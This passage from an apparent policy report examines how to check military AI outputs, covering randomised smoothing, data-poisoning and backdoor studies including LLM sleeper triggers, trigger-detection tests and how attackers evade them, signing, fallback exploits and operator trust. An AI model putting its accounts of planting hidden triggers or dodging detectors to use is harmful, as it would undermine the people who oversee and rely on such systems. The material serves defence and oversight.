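where P is the share of normal performance that the system keeps under attack, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to 1. If an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed from 20 to 5 kilometres an hour, P is 0.25. With T = 0.5, C = 0.45 and equal weights, E is 2.5. The goal is to raise E by 40% during each exercise. A higher score means a better red team, so it will not by itself establish that a vehicle or drone is safe to use.

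In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian argues that earlier work focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and development process around it. But SABER leaves out language models like the one at headquarters, because DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits it to models that classify or detect things.

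The main work is recent, and no test results appear to be public yet. HigherGov, which tracks government contracts, lists a two-year award to BAE Systems of up to $3.9 million, starting on 1 February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract for physical attack techniques and field tests. If the planned timetable runs from BAE's start date, the drone exercise will begin in about March 2027.

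### Randomised smoothing

Most defences against adversarial images are supported by experiments, but randomised smoothing has a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard version of this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The computer makes many copies of an image and adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy. It then runs the model on all of them and reports the most common label.

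Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change to the original image can alter the reported label if the size of the change is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise (its standard deviation), and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

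Suppose the noise is 0.5, and noisy copies of the drone's image come out as "truck" with probability 0.9 and "bus" with probability 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64

The formula works because changing the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many copies can change label. After a shift of size d, the probability of "truck" is at least Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve to the left of x. This minimum falls to Φ(0), or 50%, at d = 0.64, which is the smallest shift at which "bus" could become as likely as "truck".

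The drone has to estimate these probabilities. If the detector labels 900 of 1,000 copies "truck", the true probability is at least about 0.87, with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius to about 0.56. A detector that processes 30 images a second would take 33 seconds to label those 1,000 copies. The noise also makes the model less accurate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' model classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% correctly with a guaranteed radius of 0.5.

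A radius of 0.64 is small compared with the changes an enemy can make to a scene. Each pixel has three colour values, so turning one black pixel white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which exceeds the radius. If the change is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the guarantee allows less than half a brightness level out of 255. The guarantee covers faint changes across the whole image, such as those an intruder might make in the drone's memory, but not a printed sheet placed on a roof.

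Smoothing's guarantee, like any robustness guarantee, can hold for a wrong label. If the detector mistakes a plywood launcher for a real one, smoothing may certify "launcher" with a large radius. An object of a type missing from the training data causes the same problem.

Other guarantees apply to patches. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) hides parts of the image with a series of masks, at least one of which must hide the whole patch, and compares the model's answers. On ImageNet, it could guarantee a correct answer for 62.1% of images against any square patch covering 2% of the pixels. An armed force could use this method against small stickers, but the guarantee does not extend to patches above the stated size or to decoys.

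### How little poison a model needs

Poisoning training data lets an enemy teach a model to respond to a pattern chosen in advance. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign detector on images that included stop signs with a small sticker, mislabeled as speed-limit signs. The detector worked normally on ordinary signs but misread more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker. An enemy could use the same method to make a drone's detector ignore any launcher with a certain mark.

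Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that training a large language model on more clean text hardly makes it harder to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

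Souly and colleagues implanted a simple fault. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The trained models wrote normally until the phrase appeared, then produced gibberish. That would disrupt a headquarters, but officers would notice it at once. A false but plausible ranking of targets would be far more dangerous, and they did not test whether 250 documents could implant one. They also did not test whether the fault would survive the further training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. In a related experiment, a trigger that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened with further training on clean text.

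Their tests of fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular job, may matter more to an armed force. The researchers trained Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Again, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A force that fine-tunes a model on reports labelled by a contractor therefore cannot rely on a large number of clean examples to dilute a few malicious ones.

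### Provenance and filtering

Provenance, a record of where each item of data came from, makes poisoning harder and limits the damage afterwards. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) examined collections that list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images. Some addresses had expired, and anyone could buy them and put new pictures there. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a collection of 400 million images, or about 40,000 images. Checking each download against a published hash of the original image would expose a swap, but it would also reject pictures that a website had harmlessly resized.

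If every training item has a signed record of its origin, developers who discover a hostile source can remove its material and retrain the model. But a contractor can sign a false label, and a web page may already have been malicious when someone first collected it.

Filtering checks the content of incoming data. *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority*, by Blake, recommends checking that the data has the right format and that its values fall within accepted ranges. These rules would catch a coordinate outside the theatre of war, but not a false statement in a correctly formatted report. Blake works for a company that sells filtering equipment and gives no measured results.

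In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were too few. This suggests that a filter that removed 60% of poisoned documents would stop an attacker who planted 250. An attacker who expected the filter could plant 625, so that 250 got through. If the filter missed only 1%, the attacker would need to plant 25,000, which is much harder to arrange and to hide. But this arithmetic assumes that documents get through at random, and an attacker who can test drafts against the filter will plant only those that pass.

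### Tests for hidden triggers

When a model may already be poisoned, testers can look for the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang et al., 2019) searches, for each label, for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to images of every kind. If one label needs an unusually small pattern, this suggests that someone planted it. The method works less well if the trigger is large or affects only one type of object.

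Other tests run while the model is in use. *STRIP* (Gao et al., 2019) blends each new image with a series of unrelated ones and runs the model on every blend. A normal image of a truck will produce many different labels, because the other pictures interfere. A strong trigger keeps forcing the same label, and the test detects it by that repetition. When tuned to reject 1% of clean images, the test missed fewer than 1% of triggers on three collections of small pictures. On a flight with 2,000 clean images, that setting would cause about 20 false alarms.

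The low miss rate applies to triggers that work on any object. An enemy who wants to hide launchers can train the model so that the trigger works only on a launcher. Blending the launcher with other images then weakens the trigger along with the object, and the test may fail to detect the trigger.

For language models, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a test based on the model's internal activations. The researchers tried it on models they had trained to misbehave on a trigger. In more than 99% of random pairings of a triggered answer with a normal one, the test gave the triggered answer the higher suspicion score. The share of triggered answers the test would miss is a separate figure, which depends on the score at which testers set the alarm. The researchers warned that triggers planted for an experiment may be easier to detect than ones that arise in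 other ways.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that testing also has a theoretical limit. A malicious supplier could hide a digital signature check in a model, which would then behave normally unless the input contained a valid signature made with the supplier's secret key. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find the fault. Testers who can examine the weights have a better chance, but the paper proves that backdoors in some simple types of model can be hidden from them too.

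Researchers measured each published miss rate on triggers they had made or chosen, so none of these rates applies directly to a military model. An armed force can get a more relevant figure by having one team plant triggers in copies of its own detector and another team look for them. If the second team finds all of 30 planted triggers, the formula used for the roof decals gives a miss rate of at most 9.5%, though again only for the kinds of trigger the first team thought of.

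### Comparing a result with the world

Because tests of the model and its data leave these gaps, important results also need evidence from outside the computation, such as readings from a second sensor. That sensor is most useful if it measures something different from the first. A plywood launcher may look real in a photograph, but it has no warm engine to show up in a thermal image, and wood reflects radar differently from metal. Better decoys include heaters and radar reflectors, but each additional sensor a decoy has to fool makes it more expensive to build.

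Checking whether detections are physically plausible takes less work. If each pixel covers 5 centimetres of ground, an apparent truck 140 pixels long measures 7 metres, which is reasonable. One that measures 2 metres is probably a model, a picture or a mistake. If two detections labelled as the same truck are three kilometres and one minute apart, the truck would have had to travel at 180 kilometres an hour. A full-sized decoy that stays still will pass both tests.

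Reifschneider tested this kind of check for the disguised boats. The camera supplies the type of boat, and radar measures its speed and how quickly it is approaching the port. Software compares both measurements with limits based on records of harmless boats of that type. In the simulated attacks, boats that looked like pleasure craft headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots. The limit on approach speed caught 94% to 95% of them, while a limit on speed alone caught 12%. Many pleasure boats go that fast, but few do so while heading straight for the port.

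The attacker can stay below both limits, but only by taking at least 31 minutes to cover the last six nautical miles. A boat that turns towards the port late can leave the defenders only about a minute to respond after the alarm. Together, the two limits flagged 49 of every 1,000 harmless approaches. If only one boat in 1,000 is hostile, nearly every alarm will be false, so the check is better suited to deciding which boats a patrol should inspect than which to shoot at. Reifschneider used recorded transponder positions in place of radar tracks, and data from real equipment may differ.

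Stored data needs an age check based on when someone last observed the site, since editing or copying a record can give it a new date. If 2% of sites changed use each year, 18% of ten-year-old records would be wrong, as the record behind the Minab strike was. The acceptable age depends on the object. A bridge seen last month is probably still there, but a truck at 60 kilometres an hour can be ten kilometres away in ten minutes. The headquarters software should therefore label each proposed target with the date of the oldest observation behind it.

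### When two sources are not independent

A second source adds little if the same deception fools both. Suppose that a decoy fools a camera 80% of the time and a thermal sensor 20% of the time. If the two errors are unrelated, the decoy fools both sensors with probability

0.8 × 0.2 = 16%

If the builder adds a heater so that the thermal sensor accepts 90% of the decoys that fool the camera, the probability that a decoy fools both rises to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Testers have to try both sensors on the same deceptions and count how often they fail together, because this can't be calculated from separate accuracy figures alone.

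Shared dependencies are often hard to see on a screen:

| Apparent confirmation | What the sources share | What could fool both |
|---|---|---|
| Two detectors agree about one frame | The image, and perhaps the training data | A decoy or a printed pattern |
| An object's label fits its motion in the same video | The camera | Altered video |
| A ship's declared type fits its reported track | One transponder, which the crew controls | False transponder messages |
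| Two drones of the same model report the same truck | The detector's weights | A hidden trigger |
| A target list matches the map | One old survey | Any change since the survey |
| Several reports describe the same site | One informant | A lie or an honest mistake |

Even without AI, reports that repeat a single informant have misled governments. In 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. A presidential commission found in 2005 that this judgement rested almost entirely on one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. A language model that reads several hundred reports could count five retellings of one claim as five confirmations. To prevent this, the headquarters has to record the original source of each claim and count sources instead of reports.

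A human check has the same weakness. An analyst who looks at the drone's frame after the software has drawn a box marked "launcher" is judging the same image, with the model's answer already in view. It is better for the analyst to examine the frame before seeing the label, and better still to have other evidence, such as a view from a second drone at a different angle. Analysts can also miss things. Reifschneider cites a simulated surveillance test in which two-thirds of the operators missed an important event in the area they were watching, and experienced staff did no better than novices. For a proposed strike, independent confirmation therefore means that a named person has looked at recent evidence from a different source and can say what it was.

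## Choosing checks for a system and deciding what happens when one fails

A recent observation from a different source is the strongest check on a target, but armed forces cannot get one for every target marked on a map. They have to decide which results need which checks, and what happens when a check fails.

| Check | Claims it can support | Whom or what the recipient must trust | Added time | Added data | Works without a link? |
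|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Authentic input, approved model, unaltered result, fresh result | The holders of the keys and the software that fills in the record | Milliseconds | 64 to 4,627 bytes per signature | Yes, until the keys expire |
| Attestation | Approved model, unaltered result | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | Usually 1% to 21% on current GPUs | A few kilobytes at each start | Partly: the recipient has to send a random number |
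| Recomputation | Approved model, correct computation | The second machine and its copy of the model | From a fifth of the original time to all of it | The whole input, unless the checker already has it | Only with a second chip on board |
| Proof of inference | Approved model, correct computation, unaltered result | The proof system and the verifier's software | Minutes | 4.6 to 141 megabytes | No, because the proof has to reach the recipient |
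| Input checks | True of the world, though never with certainty; sometimes authentic input | The independence of the second source | Milliseconds for a plausibility test, minutes for a second drone | From nothing to a new set of images | Plausibility tests only |

The column on trust is the best guide to combining checks, because a second check adds little protection if it depends on the same company or key as the first. An attestation from one maker's chip and a recomputation on another maker's chip have different weaknesses, so an enemy would have to defeat both.

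### A design for the drone

The drone's radio limits which checks it can use. At 100 kilobits a second, a 64-byte signature takes about 5 milliseconds to send, and a 4,627-byte quantum-resistant one takes about 0.4 seconds. A proof of 4.6 megabytes, about the smallest that the 2026 systems produce for a large model, would take about six minutes. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers six kilometres in that time, so this drone sends no proofs.

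| Step | When | Data sent by radio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the signed model, software and settings | Before take-off | None | Seconds |
| Run the detector on two chips and compare | Before each message | None | About 33 milliseconds, in parallel |
| Send the detection with an authentication code | Before any action | 136 bytes | 11 milliseconds |
| Send one signature for up to 50 detections | Before a strike, otherwise when the link allows | 4,627 bytes | 0.4 seconds |
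| Send the signed part of the image that shows the truck | Before a strike | About 108 kilobytes | 9 seconds |
| Get a view from another drone or sensor | Before a strike | Uses another link | Minutes |
| Recompute results from the stored frames | After landing | None | Hours |

Signing in batches averages 229 bytes per detection, compared with 4,715 for signing each one separately. At one detection a second, batching uses 2% of the link's capacity instead of 38%. The authentication code is enough to justify sending a second drone to look. Before a strike, the drone should sign the record at once without waiting for a full batch, because a signature is harder to forge than the code.

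The operator also needs a picture. The camera can divide each full-HD frame into 510 squares of up to 64 × 64 pixels, build a hash tree over them and sign the root together with the time. The drone can then send only the squares that contain the truck. A truck 140 pixels long and 50 wide, aligned with the grid, touches at most eight squares, or 98 kilobytes uncompressed. The hashes and the camera's signature make up the rest of the 108 kilobytes.

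The station checks the squares against the signature and runs its own copy of the detector on them while the operator looks at them. Its score will differ a little from the drone's, because the drone's detector saw the whole frame at a lower resolution. But an intruder who made up the truck would have no signed picture of it.

This design does not protect against an intruder who suppresses a detection, because the station then has no detection to query. The unreported truck would appear only in the stored frames, which can be checked only if the drone returns.

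### A design for the headquarters

At headquarters, the limits are computing time and staff. Suppose the server takes ten seconds to read a batch of reports and write a summary. With checks, the sequence is:

1. Software checks the signature on each report and the date when someone last observed each site. This takes well under a second.
2. The approved model runs on secure hardware, which may stretch the ten seconds to 12.
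3. A second server, with a different administrator, checks the summary token by token. It has to read all the reports again, so the safe allowance is another 12 seconds.
4. The first server signs the record, and the officer's software checks the signature.

The officer gets the summary after about 25 seconds instead of 10. A proof of inference can follow minutes later if an ally needs one.

Confirming targets takes far longer. If an analyst needs ten minutes to examine recent evidence from another source, checking 340 targets a day, the average in the Iran campaign, would take 57 hours, or about seven analysts on eight-hour shifts. The 1,000 targets of the first day would have needed 21 analysts. Those are small numbers for a campaign of that size, but the estimate holds only if recent imagery exists and targets arrive evenly. Analysts also have less time to check each target when it is dynamic.

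The risk is that the number of analysts will not grow with the number of targets. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the first day's total of targets was ten times what US forces could process before Maven. With the same number of analysts, each target would get a tenth of the attention.

A bill in the House of Representatives would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That wording may not be strict enough, because the outdated map record behind the Minab strike could count as a non-AI source, and it would have confirmed the target.

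### Acting before every check is finished

Some systems accept a result at once and check it afterwards. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding et al., 2025) proposes this for AI services that run on a blockchain. The user accepts an answer as soon as a valid attestation arrives, which takes less than a second. Other machines can then dispute the answer for a set period, and the server has to produce cryptographic proofs for a random sample of less than 1% of answers. A server that cheats loses a deposit.

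The sampling may cost more than it seems. Chan and colleagues give the average cost of an answer as

C = C_TEE + ρ · C_proof

where C_TEE is the cost of running the model on secure hardware, C_proof is the cost of a proof and ρ is the share of answers proved. They also estimate that a proof takes more than 1,000 times as long as inference. Proving 1% of answers would then add more than ten times the cost of inference, which is hard to reconcile with their claim to keep 99% of normal throughput. With FlashProve's lower overhead, it would still add 72% to 94%, and recomputing every answer could cost less.

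The deposit is a bigger obstacle to military use, because no penalty can reverse a strike. Acting on a provisional result makes sense if the action is easy to undo, such as sending a second drone. The signature, the freshness check, the recomputation and the independent view must all come before a strike. Random audits, proofs for allies and the recomputation of stored frames can only support a later review.

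That review is still worth preparing for, because an armed force may not know whether AI contributed to a civilian death when reporters or campaigners ask. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* reports that the US department said it could not determine whether AI had played a part when it was pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024. Signed result records, kept with the strike orders that relied on them, would show whether it had.

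### What to do when a check fails

A failed check rarely has an obvious cause, and the operator may have only seconds to react. Commanders should therefore choose the response for each type of result in advance.

| Response | When it is suitable | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the result | A false result could lead to a strike | Damage genuine messages so that the station rejects them all |
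| Fall back to a simpler system | The work cannot stop | Cause failures until operators switch to a system that is easier to deceive |
| Ask a person | Failures are rare and there is time | Cause so many failures that nobody examines them properly |
| Proceed with a warning | Delay is more dangerous than a mistake | Cause harmless failures for weeks, until operators ignore the warning |

Rejecting every output that fails a check lets an enemy disable the AI by corrupting its messages. If the radio has no error correction, a single wrong bit invalidates a signature, so the enemy can block each message with a short burst of interference instead of jamming the whole transmission. When the AI is used to find targets, losing its detections for an hour is usually better than striking a false target. The tradeoff is different for a ship's missile alarm, because a crew that discards a genuine warning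 may not get another.

Automatic lockouts make it easier for an enemy to silence a working drone. Suppose the station blocks any drone after five invalid signatures. An enemy with a radio could trigger the block by sending five junk messages labelled "drone 17". The station should discard such messages without counting them against the drone, since anyone could have sent them. But a record with a valid signature and the wrong model hash is a good reason to stop trusting the drone, because the record was signed with the drone's own key.

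Attackers have exploited fallbacks on the internet. In 2014 Google researchers published POODLE, an attack on web browsers that retried failed connections with older encryption. The attacker interrupted connections until the browser fell back to a version from 1996, then exploited a flaw in that version. A military equivalent would be a station that accepts unsigned detections whenever signed ones stop arriving. A fallback needs its own signatures and tests, and a person should have to approve the switch to it. For the drone, the fallback could be an operator who looks at signed pictures without a detector.

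The Minab strike suggests that a warning can be a weak safeguard. Senior officers reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence without an enemy first wearing down their attention. For strikes, overriding a failed check should require a second named officer and a written reason in the signed log.

### Fifty false alarms for each real one

Suppose a headquarters checks 10,000 results a day, one of which an enemy has tampered with. The check detects 99% of tampered results and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the others. On an average day it produces

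9,999 × 0.005 ≈ 50 false alarms

and 0.99 real ones. The probability that a given alarm is real is therefore 0.99 / 50.99, or 1.9%. An analyst who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 98% of the time.

One tampered result a day is also a heavy attack. If the enemy tampers with only one result a year, the staff will see about 18,000 false alarms for that one tampered result. For half the alarms to be real, even with one tampered result a day, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

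Running a second check on the flagged results helps more than slightly improving the first check. If the second check also has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and its errors are independent of the first's, both will wrongly flag the same result only about once every four days. If each check detects 99% of tampering, the two together still catch 98%. The second check can be slow because it handles only 51 results a day.

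Sound cryptography does not prevent false alarms, because most come from the equipment and procedures around it:

- Noise damages messages. If one bit in 100,000 arrives wrong and the radio does not correct it, about 1% of 136-byte messages fail, but 31% of 4,715-byte messages do.
- An engineer updates the model, but the new approved hash has not reached every station.
- A certificate expires during a long flight, or a clock drifts.
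- A gateway changes a label and does not sign it again.
- Two types of GPU round a number differently.
- A restart resets the drone's message counter.

When a check fails, the software should report the cause as precisely as it can. A hash that matches last week's approved model suggests a late update, but a hash that nobody has approved may need an investigator within minutes. Grouping alarms with a common cause also prevents one expired certificate from producing hundreds of separate warnings.

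Some oversight proposals would depend on this sorting. Just Security describes a Senate bill that would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) calls for independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. At ten minutes per alarm, 51 alarms would take one analyst more than an eight-hour shift, and a board could study very few of them.

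### How operators treat a machine's advice

All these designs leave the last step to a person, who may follow machine advice that they should have rejected (automation bias) or reject advice that they should have followed (algorithm aversion).

The best direct evidence from a military group comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In the study, 236 West Point cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. They answered, received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

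When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age. These figures are more useful to a commander than the lower rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, which include trials in which the advice was correct.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same rate as the public. That figure is harder to interpret because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include cadets whose first answer already matched the advice and who had no reason to switch.

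Too much distrust can also lead to deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that result under extreme stress.

The cadets' results are encouraging, but the test took a median of 12 minutes and nobody's life depended on it. It could not measure what happens after ten hours of alarms, or how often people overlook something because the machine did not flag it. A suppressed drone detection would cause that kind of oversight.

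Civilian studies suggest that people who have a chance to check an AI's output are not always sceptical of it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 users of a tool for reviewing research papers reported high trust in its unchecked summaries, even though the tool made them stop at checkpoints. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people relied too much on an AI's advice most often when their trust was highest, and too little when it was low.

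The warning Oliverio reported, that human approval may not be enough, came from a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented an armed force or a supplier, so the testimony is better read as an expert warning than as evidence from operations. The arithmetic supports the warning where one officer has to approve hundreds of targets a day. Human approval could be a much more meaningful check if there were enough analysts and a rule protecting their ten minutes.

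### Whether a "verified" label would mislead

A single "verified" mark on a target would probably increase misplaced trust. The evidence is indirect because no published experiment appears to have tested such a mark on military operators.

In the West Point test, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser, human or AI, was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged confidence, and for a real system it could be. In the experiment, however, the description nearly doubled the rate even though it had no connection with whether the advice was right.

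Labels can also change how people judge content without them. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people social-media posts, some with pictures labelled "AI-generated". The label described only how the picture was made, but people treated it as evidence about the post's claim. They correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with labelled pictures, instead of 82.1%. They also believed fewer true claims with labelled pictures and more false claims with unlabelled ones. People still relied on the labels when some were wrong.

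A "verified" mark could have the same effects in reverse. A plywood decoy detected as a launcher would look more convincing with a valid certificate, while a genuine detection would look false if it arrived without its signature because the link dropped. The mark also would not show how accurate the detector is. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, and 30% in snow, compared with 84% for human analysts.

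The screen should show what the software checked and what it did not, for example: "Approved detector. Camera image signed at 14:32. No second source." It could also show the detector's measured error rate in similar weather. Showing this only after the operator has recorded a first judgment would reduce the label's influence, though *Usable Is Not Enough* cites earlier research in which people disliked designs that made them stop and think.

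An armed force can test the display before using it. Trainers would include decoys that have valid certificates in an exercise and count how often operators approve them, with and without the mark. If the mark raised the approval rate from 8% to 12%, about 880 independent decoy trials with each version of the display would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

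## Getting the system approved and keeping the approval current

Before an armed force uses an AI system, officials have to decide that the system and its checks are good enough. In the United States, a system needs up to three approvals, each from different people and based on different evidence. When the supplier issues a new model, officials have to decide how much testing to repeat.

### Who approves a military AI system

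A senior person called the authorising official grants the authority to operate and accepts the security risk for their organisation. The official normally bases this decision on a plan of the system's security measures, an assessor's report on how well they work, and a list of weaknesses still to fix. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) makes NIST's standards the minimum for national security systems, unless a committee of senior officials decides otherwise. It also puts the director of the NSA in charge of cryptography for these systems.

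A security review can find a shared password or an unencrypted link, but measuring how often the detector mistakes a bus for a truck requires testing. The developers test the system first, then independent operational testers try it with ordinary troops in realistic conditions. For major programmes, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the operational testing.

Autonomous weapons need a further review under the U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use, and military lawyers check that any new weapon is legal. The 2023 revision added a one-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to guide programmes through the process, Breaking Defense reported at the time. The directive sets no specific testing protocols for AI,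 according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* (U.S. Congress) tightened the rules for notifying lawmakers when the Pentagon waives the directive.

The drone would need this review if it fired on its own detections, but not if an operator chose every target. The headquarters model would not need it because it only ranks targets, even though it could influence far more strikes than one drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software linking finding a target to striking it should count as a weapon system in its own right.

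### What an assessor should ask for

None of these approvals fully covers output checks. A security assessor may look at the keys and ignore the model, while an operational tester may do the reverse. Whoever judges the checks needs the following documents.

| Document | What the assessor should learn from it | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of claims | Which of the six claims each result's certificate supports | The word "verified" with no list |
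| Map of entry points | Who could reach each place where a result can change | No entry for the supplier's own staff |
| Signed manifest | The exact weights, software and settings under review | Missing prompts or reporting thresholds |
| Key plan | Who holds each key, when it expires and what happens if it is lost | One contractor holds the keys and runs the server |
| Data history | Where the training data came from, and which later steps others can repeat | "Proprietary" as the only answer |
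| Test report | Detection and false-alarm rates, with the number and type of trials | "100% detection" with no number of trials |
| Failure plan | What operators do when a check fails, and who may override it | Unsigned results accepted when signed ones stop |
| Change plan | Which updates require which tests, and how to go back | A supplier who can update the system remotely |
| Sample records | Real signed results that the assessor can check with separate software | Records that only the supplier's tool can read |

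Checking the sample records is the quickest way to test the other eight documents. If the assessor's own software cannot match a record from a trial flight to the stored frame, the approved weights and the right public key, there is little point in reading those documents yet.

### Tests with planted tampering

Some checks should catch every case. If a tester changes one bit of the weights, the hash comparison has to fail, and a single acceptance means that something is broken. For these checks, variety matters more than repetition. Testers could:

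- load an older model that officials have withdrawn
- raise the drone's reporting threshold from 0.50 to 0.95
- replay yesterday's message, then delay one of today's by an hour
- send an attestation from a genuine chip that is not on the list
- remove a signature and see whether the detection still reaches the map
- change the mark on the screen after the station has checked the message.

Other checks, such as the token check for summaries, catch tampering only some of the time. The supplier should state a detection rate for such a check, and the assessor should demand enough trials to support it. At 95% confidence, the numbers are:

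| Claimed detection rate | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

Testers have to choose a column of the table before they start. Otherwise, a supplier whose check missed the 200th change could ask for more trials until the figures looked acceptable. The planted changes also have to resemble those an enemy would make, because a check that catches 299 replaced paragraphs may still miss a single changed name.

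The false alarm rate takes longer to measure. In the earlier headquarters calculation, it had to be about one in 10,000. To show that the rate is no higher, testers need 29,956 untampered results without an alarm. At 300 summaries a day, that would take 100 days of normal work, so testers would have to run stored reports through the system instead.

The people who plant the changes should not work for the supplier. Congress has given such teams some protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a provision that requires the Pentagon to give Congress a specified certification before abolishing certain red teams that support operational testing.

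### Sections 1512, 1513 and 1533

The main legal requirements for military AI security are in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, enacted on 18 December 2025.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security policy for all its AI systems within 180 days. The policy must address model tampering, supply-chain attacks, instructions hidden in prompts, and model files that run an attacker's code when loaded. It must also include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring that protect AI against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". These standards are the closest the act comes to output checks, but the Pentagon chooses the method.

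*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a security framework for the companies that develop, store or host the Pentagon's AI. The framework must cover weights, training data and evaluation software, and address risks such as poisoning, counterfeit parts and insiders. The Pentagon must then make the framework's practices binding on contractors. Protection must be proportionate to the damage that theft or tampering could do, and the secretary must weigh the security gained against how much the measures would slow AI down. A supplier might use that last provision to resist expensive tests of an office assistant, but it would have a much weaker argument for resisting tests of a detector that guides strikes.

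Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the Pentagon's existing scheme for checking contractors' cybersecurity began with the defence act for 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025. At that pace, the AI rules would become final in about 2031.

Section 1533 requires a team from across the department to write a common framework for assessing AI models. The Congressional Research Service says the framework will include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles. Kraus (2026) writes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that it will apply to all major AI systems. Kraus expects that the Pentagon may apply it less cautiously than the wording suggests, because the department's own strategy accepts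 more risk.

### NSPM-11 and unauthorised changes

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Under its section on assurance, agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

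Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, connect the clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which refused to drop contract terms against using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government wanted to ensure that a supplier could not switch off a deployed system. The clause's wording also covers an intruder who edits the weights.

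Signed manifests can enforce the part about modification on the drone, but a model on the supplier's own servers needs attestation or recomputation. Without such a check, a contract clause only gives the government grounds to act after it learns of the change some other way. The memorandum does not define "materially", but this matters less if the system uses hashes, because they will reveal any change and officials can then judge its importance.

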